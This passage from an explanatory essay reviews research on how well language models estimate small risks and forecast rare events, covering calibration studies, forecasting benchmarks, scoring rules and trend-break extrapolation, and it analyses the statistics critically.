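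The benchmark also has a group of "salience" tests, with prompts about events that are easy to recall because they are vivid or recent. But in this group, Huang and colleagues measured whether a model's choice between two answers depended on their order, which it did in 30% to 66% of comparisons. They could also tell from the models' internal activity, with 98% accuracy, whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged relying on ease of recall. However, the prompt meant to encourage this described vivid events as feeling more frequent "than they actually are", which is itself a warning, so the two prompts differed more in wording than in meaning.

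### News stories and real forecasts

News stories are a more natural example, and real forecasting questions eventually have a known answer. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from sites where people forecast or bet on future events. They removed trivial and purely personal questions, such as whether a certain user would be active on the site, and drew 150 from the remaining 392, 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered every question twice, once unaided and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. All the events happened after the models' training data ended.

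The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, first averaged over the four models and then for GPT-5, the newest of them.

| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
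| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

News helped in finance and sports, and hurt in entertainment and technology. It made almost no difference overall: 382 of 600 answers were correct without news, and 373 were correct with it. GPT-5 did no worse with news in any category, and its total rose slightly, from 94 to 99 correct answers out of 150.

Each category has only 25 questions, so one question is worth four percentage points, and the standard error of a single model's accuracy is about ten points. The two largest changes, DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% in entertainment and GPT-4.1's rise from 40% to 68% in finance, are only seven answers each. Several models got worse in the same category, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions.

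Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations and found errors that resemble availability bias. Without news, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13, reasoning that it had little time left to break through 6,000. The model reversed its answer after reading headlines about record highs, an error Karkar and Chopra call recency bias. In another case, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. They call this rumour overweighting. News could also change how a model interpreted the question. One model took a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, to be about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which dominated the search results.

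The stock-market and tariff cases show how a model could overreact to news, but they can't show how often it happens. Headlines about coming tariffs are real evidence, and events with a 60% probability fail to happen 40% of the time, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove that the model overreacted. The researchers also chose cases in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one, while in finance news more often turned a wrong answer into a right one. To show that models overreact, one would have to collect all the events whose probability a model raised to, say, 60% after reading the news, and check whether clearly fewer than 60% of them happened.

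The probabilities in this study are not reliable enough for that. In the published examples, the models' confidence figure sometimes seems to be the probability of a yes and sometimes their confidence in whichever answer they gave. This could explain why GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

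### Why changing the prompt can't reveal a slant from training

All these tests compare a model's answers with its own answers to a slightly different prompt. Suppose a model's estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is log *p* + *s*, where log *p* is the true value and *s* is a bias that comes from its training text. Adding an example to the prompt changes the estimate to log *p* + *s* + *e*. The difference between the two estimates is *e*, because *s* cancels out.

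The slant cancels out, however large it is, so a model that greatly overestimates the murder rate because of crime reporting would still pass the test if examples in the prompt didn't change its estimate. If the examples changed the estimate too much, even a model with no slant would fail.

An older study, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), is more relevant to the question of training. It drew on the availability heuristic to test models that write computer programs. The researchers suspected that such a model might answer with the solution to a related problem that is more common in its training text. When OpenAI's Codex had to square the sum of some numbers, for example, it gave the function a suitable name but squared the numbers before adding them. The suspected cause is relevant here because it lies in the training text, but the error is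 in a program rather than an estimate of probability.

The effect of a prompt may also depend on the training data. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compares how easily text in the prompt changes a model's answers with how often the relevant pairs of names and answers occur in the Pile, the training data for Pythia-6.9b. The prompt mattered less for pairs that occurred more often, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). If the same is true of risks, a news story in the prompt should change a model's estimate more for an obscure industrial hazard than for murder. A large effect in a prompt test could then be a sign that the training data contained too little about the danger rather than too much.

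### Other reasons for errors about small risks

To find a slant from training, researchers have to examine the errors in a model's estimates directly. But a model can misjudge small risks for reasons unrelated to media coverage.

Random error alone can make rare events look more common than they are, as it does in people's estimates of causes of death. Averaging a model's answers can inflate the estimate further. Suppose the true probability is 1%, and a model answers 3% half the time and 0.33% the other half. The answers are too high and too low by the same factor of three, but their arithmetic mean is 1.67%. Their geometric mean, which Lichtenstein and colleagues used for their participants' estimates, is 1%.

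Models may also be biased towards numbers that are common in text. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that word choice, word order and the frequency of the numbers all strongly affected models' behaviour, and that the models were generally less well calibrated than simple baselines. An American's yearly risk of dying in a tornado was about 1 in 2.3 million in the 1970s. A model that gave round percentages and never went below 1% would overestimate that risk by a factor of at least 23,000, regardless of how much newspapers covered tornadoes.

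Another possibility is that the model's probabilities don't fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often break the rules of probability theory in much the same ways as people. They draw a parallel with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler. According to this theory, a person imagines *N* cases, counts the number *S* in which the event happens, and then moves the result towards one half to allow for the small sample. The estimate is

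(*S* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*),

where *β* sets the size of the adjustment. With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, an event that happens in none of the ten imagined cases gets a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. This is so whether its true probability is 1% or one in a million. The theory also explains why the parts of a risk can add up to more than the whole. If someone judges floods with a storm and floods without one separately, and imagines no case of either, the two estimates add up to 17%, but a single estimate for all floods would be 8%.

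Noise, round numbers and incoherence can all make a model overestimate rare events, but they don't explain why it would overestimate tornadoes more than lightning.

Overweighting a stated probability in a choice is different from overestimating it, so experiments with gambles can also be mistaken for evidence of overestimation. These experiments usually draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Someone who knows that a ticket has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 might pay $30 for it, although it is worth only $10 on average. That person acts as if the chance were 3%, but would still say it was 1% if asked.

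Models can do badly on such choices and still do well on availability. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 avoided the biased answer 96% of the time on availability but only 75% of the time on prospect theory. Their example of a prospect theory question offers either 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count the safe choice as biased. A model that prefers the certain 100 may be too cautious, but it has not misjudged a probability, because the question states the probabilities.

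### A test that would settle the matter

The most informative comparison would be between causes of death that kill equally many people but get unequal coverage. For each cause, researchers would need the true number of deaths *D*, the number of mentions *M* in the model's training text, and the model's estimate *E*. They could then fit the equation

log(*E*/*D*) = *a* + *b* log *D* + *c* log *M*.

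The left side is the model's error. A negative *b* means that, for a given number of mentions, the error falls as deaths rise, which is what flattening alone would produce. A positive *c* means that, for a given number of deaths, the model gives higher estimates to causes with more mentions, which is availability-style bias. If the estimate is a weighted geometric average of deaths and mentions, as in the earlier example of homicide and heart disease, *c* is the weight on mentions and *b* is −*c*. If random error and round numbers explain all of the model's error, *c* should be close to zero.

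The 41 causes of death from the 1978 study would probably be too few to detect a small weight reliably. Suppose a model's remaining errors are typically a factor of three, and mentions typically vary by a factor of five among causes with the same death toll. With 40 causes, the standard error of *c* would be about 0.11, so the test could detect a weight of about 0.2 but would often miss a weight of 0.1. With 400 causes, the standard error would be 0.03. Death registries distinguish enough causes for the larger test, although many are rare diseases that hardly anyone writes about.

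Researchers would also have to count different kinds of mention separately. A murder report and a mortality table both mention homicide, but the table should make the model's estimate more accurate. They should ask the model for figures that nobody has published, such as deaths in a particular group of counties over the next six months. Adding people's estimates to the equation would help show whether the model had learned the slant in the coverage or had copied human misjudgments. Even then, the number of mentions might be correlated with something else that affects the estimates. For example, journalists may write more about causes of death that are becoming more common, and a model might reasonably expect those to kill more people next year. Training otherwise identical models on different amounts of true reporting would address this problem, but would cost much more.

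As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a model's estimates of risk with how often its training text mentions each danger. This could be done for models whose training text is public, such as Pythia. But those models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. If larger models are better at correcting for what people choose to write about, a bias found in Pythia might be smaller or absent in larger models.

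## How accurate are models on rare events whose outcomes are known?

Forecasting tests compare a model's probabilities with real outcomes rather than with its answers to another prompt. Researchers ask about events in the near future and check the model's calibration once the outcomes are known. Models that could read recent news were fairly well calibrated below 10%, but models without news were not. The best forecasting systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. However, none of these tests can show whether a model's estimate of 1% should have been 0.1%.

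### Forecasts below 10%

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all from the second half of 2024. With each question, the models got short summaries of recent news articles, and the answers became known 38 days later on average. Judging from calibration charts, Lu found the models reasonably well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for example, stayed close to perfect calibration up to about 70%, and then its accuracy dropped sharply.

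A larger test had similar results. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that had ended by October 11, 2025. The events came from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on what will happen. GPT-5's forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points for Kalshi's own prices. OpenAI's o3 was the best-calibrated model, and much of its lead over the worst came from its forecasts below 10% and above 90%, which were almost always right. But 76% of the events were in sports, and the models saw the current market prices, so a model could do well by staying close to them.

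The third test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), is less encouraging. It gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025, with no news or prices. The table shows the outcomes of the events each model rated least likely.

| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 19% |
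| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts implied that about 2 of its 36 events would happen, but 7 did. If the events were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Qwen3's low forecasts were hardly informative, since 40% of all the events in the test happened.

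GPT-5.2 has only one forecast in the table, probably because it misread the answer format. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of at least 50% in 299 of 300 cases, so it seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3 apparently did the same on many questions. This undermines Nel's conclusions that all the models were overconfident and that GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length, was the worst calibrated. The low forecasts are more trustworthy, because the misreading turns a confident "no" into a high number.

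The lack of news probably explains part of the error. Claude's training data ended in April 2025 and covered none of the six months before the questions closed, so its forecasts should have been less confident. Random error would also push the results in this direction, because many of the lowest forecasts are low by chance. This is regression to the mean again, but the table groups results by forecast, whereas the finding that people overestimate deaths from rare causes groups them by the true number of deaths, so the two don't contradict each other.

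None of the three studies tested for availability-style bias, which would require comparing heavily covered events with thinly covered ones. Yang and colleagues checked how well models remembered 100 past Kalshi events. Recall was best for entertainment and poor for weather and politics, where models often remembered the wrong outcome. A model that remembers some kinds of events better than others might also judge their frequency differently, but the researchers left the effect on forecasts an open question.

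### The best systems and the best people

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and forecasting systems have improved quickly since. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from forecasting sites and betting markets, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

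In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. By spring 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected that it would close in November. But in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi AI's, combines several models with a search for recent information.

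Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of the ten best AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. On each yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(*a*/*h*), where *a* and *h* are the probabilities that the AI team and the humans gave to what actually happened. The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so it gave actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus reported an average of −1.25 on 99 questions for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for that summer. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie.

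The claim that models match superforecasters on ForecastBench has drawn objections. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast* makes this objection; it comes from Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it owns the Superforecaster trademark. A forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with several systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

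Copying is a more serious problem, because ForecastBench gives the systems the current human price on questions from forecasting sites and markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that as of August 11, 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either, so this doesn't show that superforecasters are better than the best AI systems.

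The Metaculus results are stronger evidence, because the professionals answered the same questions and the AI systems could not see their forecasts. Rough parity with professionals on ordinary questions is therefore plausible for specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind those systems.

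### Why a good score reveals little about very small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a model says 1%. The error raises the model's expected Brier score by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

Under the Brier score, estimating 1% when the true chance is 0.1% adds the same expected penalty as estimating 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times as large as that penalty. A model could therefore overestimate every very rare event tenfold without visibly affecting its ranking.

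The log score is more sensitive. The expected penalty for the same error is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067

nats, the unit of the log score when it uses natural logarithms. That is about 40 times the log penalty for saying 50.9% instead of 50%. But it is an expected value, and the score a model actually gets depends on events that almost never happen.

No scoring rule can make up for the shortage of events. After *n* independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A century without a disaster is therefore fair evidence only against yearly chances much above 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without an event, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and one in a million takes about three million.

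Existing tests fall well short of this. Even if none of Claude's 36 unlikely events had happened, their average chance could still have been 8%. If all 464 of Lu's questions had been about very unlikely events and none had happened, the upper bound on their average chance would have been about 0.6%. Yang and colleagues' test had 72,136 yes-or-no questions, but many questions about the same event depend on each other, since one team winning a championship means that all the others lose. We also can't infer how often dams fail from how often outsiders win at sports.

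Calibration charts can also hide large errors, because they usually group all forecasts below 10% together. Suppose a model gives 9% to 50 events and 1% to another 50, and the true chances are 10% and 0.01%. The average forecast is 5% and about 5 of the 100 events will happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its estimates for the rarer events are a hundred times too high.

Ranking models by their scores may even favour those that ignore unlikely disasters. In a test with 100 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of the events will happen. A model that always forecasts zero will then outscore one that correctly forecasts 0.1%. If any of the events does happen, the model that forecast zero receives an infinite log penalty, but someone who runs the test once will probably not see that. Paleka, Goel and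 colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting benchmarks can reward this sort of gamble more generally.

The comparison between experts and models also depends on which average is used. Lu's conclusion that experts were far better than any model compares the experts' median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean, 0.1352. The experts' mean, on the 157 questions they answered, was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's on the larger set. A median doesn't reflect the size of rare, large errors. Someone who said 15% to every question would get a median of exactly 0.0225 as long as most of the events didn't happen. If a third of them did, their mean would be 0.26, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

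### Which questions people ask

Most events in forecasting tests aren't rare. The answer was yes for a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest and for 40% of those in Nel's test. People write questions about events that might well happen and that interest other people, and these are usually already in the news.

Writing questions mainly about events already in the news can make a biased model look calibrated. Suppose the chance of a naval clash between two countries is 1% in an ordinary quarter, but 10% when newspapers are full of reports about ships massing. If people only write questions in the tense quarters, a model that always says 10% will be right on average, even though its estimate would be ten times too high in an ordinary quarter. Hardly anyone writes questions about obscure industrial hazards, so the tests also rarely cover the events that an availability-style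 bias would lead a model to underestimate.

Researchers often can't wait for new outcomes, so they test models on past questions and try to hide what happened since. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong, some of which are especially serious for questions about disasters.

Questions with distant deadlines, such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, can bias a test because they can be answered early only if the answer is yes. If a researcher writes 1,000 questions about whether different disasters will happen within ten years, and each disaster has a 1% chance per year, about ten will have happened after one year, and only those ten questions will have answers. A test made from the answered questions would include only disasters that happened, so a forecaster who correctly gave each one about a 10% chance would score badly. Paleka and colleagues found that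 at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had ended early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had ended by a certain date.

Questions that researchers generate from news reports have a similar flaw, since news is mostly about things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. A test full of such questions could reward a model for treating newsworthy events as likely, which is the bias the test should detect. Some researchers add versions altered to have the opposite answer, but these are often just as oddly specific.

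Search tools can also reveal information from after the date of a forecast. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Those results would give a model an unfair hint when estimating the chance of a pandemic. This kind of hint is likely to be stronger for disasters that later became more famous. Models may also know about events after their supposed training cutoff. These problems are common enough that Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call measurement a central limitation of the field.

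Live tests avoid most of these leaks, but a model can still copy human forecasts. If it stays close to market prices, its calibration partly reflects that of the people who set them. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, a 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

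### What models take "rare" to mean

Medicine has a standard for probabilities too low for forecasting tests to measure. The European Commission defines the words that drug labels use for how often side effects occur, and "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested whether models use such words in the same way. In March 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated patients' questions about ten probability words.

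When not told to give a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers and Claude gave none in 31%. The models omitted numbers more often when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe. The researchers then instructed the models to state a single probability. The table compares the answers for mild conditions and calm patients with the official definitions and with lay people's average interpretations. The lay figures come from an earlier review, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

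| Word | Official definition | Lay people | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |

The models' average estimate for "rare" was 42 times the highest rate the official definition allows. Estimates ranged from 1.6% for Grok to 6.0% for Gemini, so even the lowest was 16 times that limit. Even when a model correctly finds the word "rare" on a drug label, its answer to a patient could put the risk at 4%.

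For "rare", "uncommon" and "common", the models came closer to the official definitions than lay people did, though they were still far off. Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, overstated this result when it announced that AI "amplifies" lay misunderstandings of such words. It is unclear how much of the models' deviation counts as a mistake, since "rare" has no fixed meaning in everyday English and the models learned mostly from ordinary writing.

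Either way, the error lies in the meaning of a word, not in availability-style bias, so it should inflate the risk of a notorious side effect and an obscure one by about the same factor. But it could easily look like availability-style bias in a study of only well-known risks, because the model's estimates would be far too high there too.

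## What happens when a trend breaks?

People preparing for a disaster need to know how large it could be, which a yes-or-no forecast doesn't tell them. A hospital facing an epidemic, for example, needs to estimate how many patients to expect and how many it might get if things go badly. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on forecasts of this kind. They chose quantities that grow faster and faster until a regime change, when the process behind the trend breaks and the past trend no longer holds. More capable models tended to do worse on long-range forecasts of these quantities. But when members of the same group rebuilt one of the tests six months later, more capable models did better, so the finding may be narrower than it first appeared.

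### Scoring a forecast of an amount

The models gave each forecast as five quantiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles). If a model's 90th percentile for measles cases in a given week is 2,000, it assigns a 10% chance to more than 2,000 cases. The high end of a forecast, where the extreme outcomes lie, is called its upper tail.

The researchers joined the five points with straight lines to get a function *F*(*z*), the probability that the outcome is at most *z*. They then used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an outcome *y*, it is

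CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*,

where 1[*y* ≤ *z*] is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. For any one threshold *z*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at most *z*. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, the score is simply the distance between that number and the outcome.

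Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They ranked about 30 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, by capability and by forecasting accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means more capable models always forecast better, and −1 means they always forecast worse.

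### Simulated games and epidemics

The first test used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. All the players were computer-controlled. The researchers gave the models a written report of each game's history up to turn 60 and asked them to forecast six quantities at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270: a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. Nine models also answered questions about turn 60 itself and made almost no mistakes, which shows that they could read the reports. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the design in more detail.

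For forecasts 30 turns ahead, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67. At 210 turns, it was −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). All four quantities that often fell during the games had negative correlations at 210 turns, but only the treasury's was statistically significant individually. The treasury lost more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds. According to an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, about half of treasury outcomes at the last two horizons fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

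A game has too many interacting parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues also simulated 50 epidemics. In their standard model, a population of *N* people contains *S* who can still catch the disease and *I* who are infected. Each day there are *βSI*/*N* new infections, where *β* is the transmission rate, and a share *γ* of the infected recover. At first almost everyone can catch the disease, so the number of infected people multiplies by about 1 + *β* − *γ* each day. With *β* = 0.375 and *γ* = 0.15, which are typical of the simulations, infections grow by 22.5% a day. If that continued for 210 days, they would multiply by about 3 × 10¹⁸, but the simulated populations had at most a million people. Growth must therefore end because too few people are left to infect. In every simulation, a public-health intervention also cut transmission by 30% to 70%.

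The models saw the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Stronger models did worse (correlation −0.62). In a control experiment, where the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, stronger models did better (+0.61), so a sudden drop is not enough to make stronger models do worse. Extending the trend past the drop also produces much smaller errors when growth is linear. If a quantity grows steadily from zero for 60 days, extending the line for another 210 days gives a forecast only 4.5 times the last observed value.

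Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth without a break, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the shape of the growth matters than that the break matters.

### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The researchers repeated the test on real data, again without labels.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
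| House prices, 19 American cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 seasons in American states | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, same seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Influenza, 50 recent American series | All horizons | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken. The house-price histories, for example, stop in December 2005, shortly before the American housing crash. The results therefore can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

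The measles data are better in this respect. They cover 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and include every season in every state with enough records and a peak of at least 50 cases. But each forecast started during the early rise and ran through the peak and decline, so every series still contained growth that was about to end.

The correlation for influenza is +0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. If something about disease data in general caused the reversal, it should appear in influenza too. Influenza also rises less steeply. Even in explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, the median overshoot was only about threefold, which leaves little room for runaway forecasts. The correlation for those epidemics was +0.22, but it is based on only seven models.

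### Why a higher upper tail can cost so much

The researchers scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss to find where the errors arose. For a 90th percentile *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is 0.9(*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q* and 0.1(*q* − *y*) if it is below. The CRPS is twice the average of these losses over all quantiles. For the four game quantities that often fell, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, but it hardly changed at the 10th percentile.

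Merrill and colleagues' explanation is that more capable models are better at recognising accelerating growth and extend it further. This raises the upper tail of their forecasts, while the lower tail stays roughly where it was. The higher upper tail helps when an epidemic is severe, but it is far above the outcome in an ordinary season. Ordinary seasons are more common, so the losses outweigh the gains.

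The explanation is incomplete, because most upper tails were too low. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average across the models, they did so 61% of the time in the games at the longest horizon and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks, so a higher 90th percentile would have helped in most measles seasons. More capable models came closer to 90% for both the games and measles.

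The bad average scores must therefore come largely from a minority of enormous overshoots. Suppose there are 1,500 cases in each of ten seasons. One model always gives 500 as its 90th percentile, for an average loss of 900. Another gives 2,000 in nine seasons and a million in the tenth. Its loss is much lower than the first model's in those nine seasons, but its average loss is about 10,000. The real scores show a similar gap. At 16 weeks, o4-mini and two other models had average CRPS values above 100,000 cases, while three older Mistral models scored around 400.

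### Why yes-or-no scores reverse the result

More capable models forecast better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds (correlation +0.45). The type of question doesn't explain the difference. When Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, capability had a correlation of +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with the CRPS.

For example, two forecasters might both give a 10% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but one puts that 10% at 2,000 cases and the other at 2 million. If there turn out to be 300 cases, both get the same good Brier score of 0.01 on whether there will be more than 1,000. But the part of the CRPS that comes from thresholds above 1,000 is 10 for the first forecaster and about 20,000 for the second.

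For measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, so the thresholds that made their CRPS worse were probably higher than almost any season reached. A benchmark with only yes-or-no questions would miss these errors, as Merrill and colleagues warn. But the errors matter less to someone who only needs to know whether cases will exceed a hospital's capacity, and a forecast of more patients than the total population is easy to catch.

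### Scale and post-training

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out each company's models in turn. The long-range correlations stayed negative every time, although the one for measles weakened to about −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

They also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight lines with no break, running each series ten times. The table gives CRPS values 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the series.

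| Version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics. In the larger model, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 63% of epidemics, and the typical forecast also got much worse. Forecasts for sixteen days ahead showed no clear effect.

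This is good evidence that the reversal isn't just a difference between companies, but it doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. All four versions received a string of numbers with no instructions. That task is more natural for a text predictor than for an assistant, so the effect may be smaller in normal use.

### Knowledge that models recall but don't use

A model that can identify data as coming from an epidemic should predict a peak. Merrill and colleagues added information to the prompt to test whether such context helped. A general warning that the trend might not continue made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, where the correlations were −0.60 and −0.50. For house prices, the warning changed the correlation from −0.67 to −0.26.

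The effect of telling the models what the data described varied widely between datasets. Giving the country and start date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, though the set of models differed slightly from the one in the table of real data. The correlation rose by 0.86 for house prices, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, but did not change for hyperinflation. Telling the models only that the numbers described a communicable disease raised the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

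Some of this improvement may come from hindsight. Recent training text covers the American housing crash, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have read about. The correlations also only compare models with each other, so they would not change if naming the data improved every model's forecasts equally.

The hyperinflation result is the most surprising, because the models knew about these episodes. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the country's economy in each of the 12 periods, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four, got all 12 right. Stronger models still forecast worse than weaker ones.

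In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right possibility but gave it almost no weight in its forecasts. The data were Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, and the prompt named only the type of data. The model wrote that hyperinflation could stabilise after a currency reform, then continued with "But following the trend" and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

The 46 correct answers are weaker evidence than this example. They show that the models identified soaring prices, which were already visible in the numbers. A good forecast has to reflect that hyperinflations end, and roughly when, but the questions didn't test this. Both wrong answers were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, for which the models accurately described the boom before the crisis. The currency collapsed in late 1997, during the period they had to forecast.

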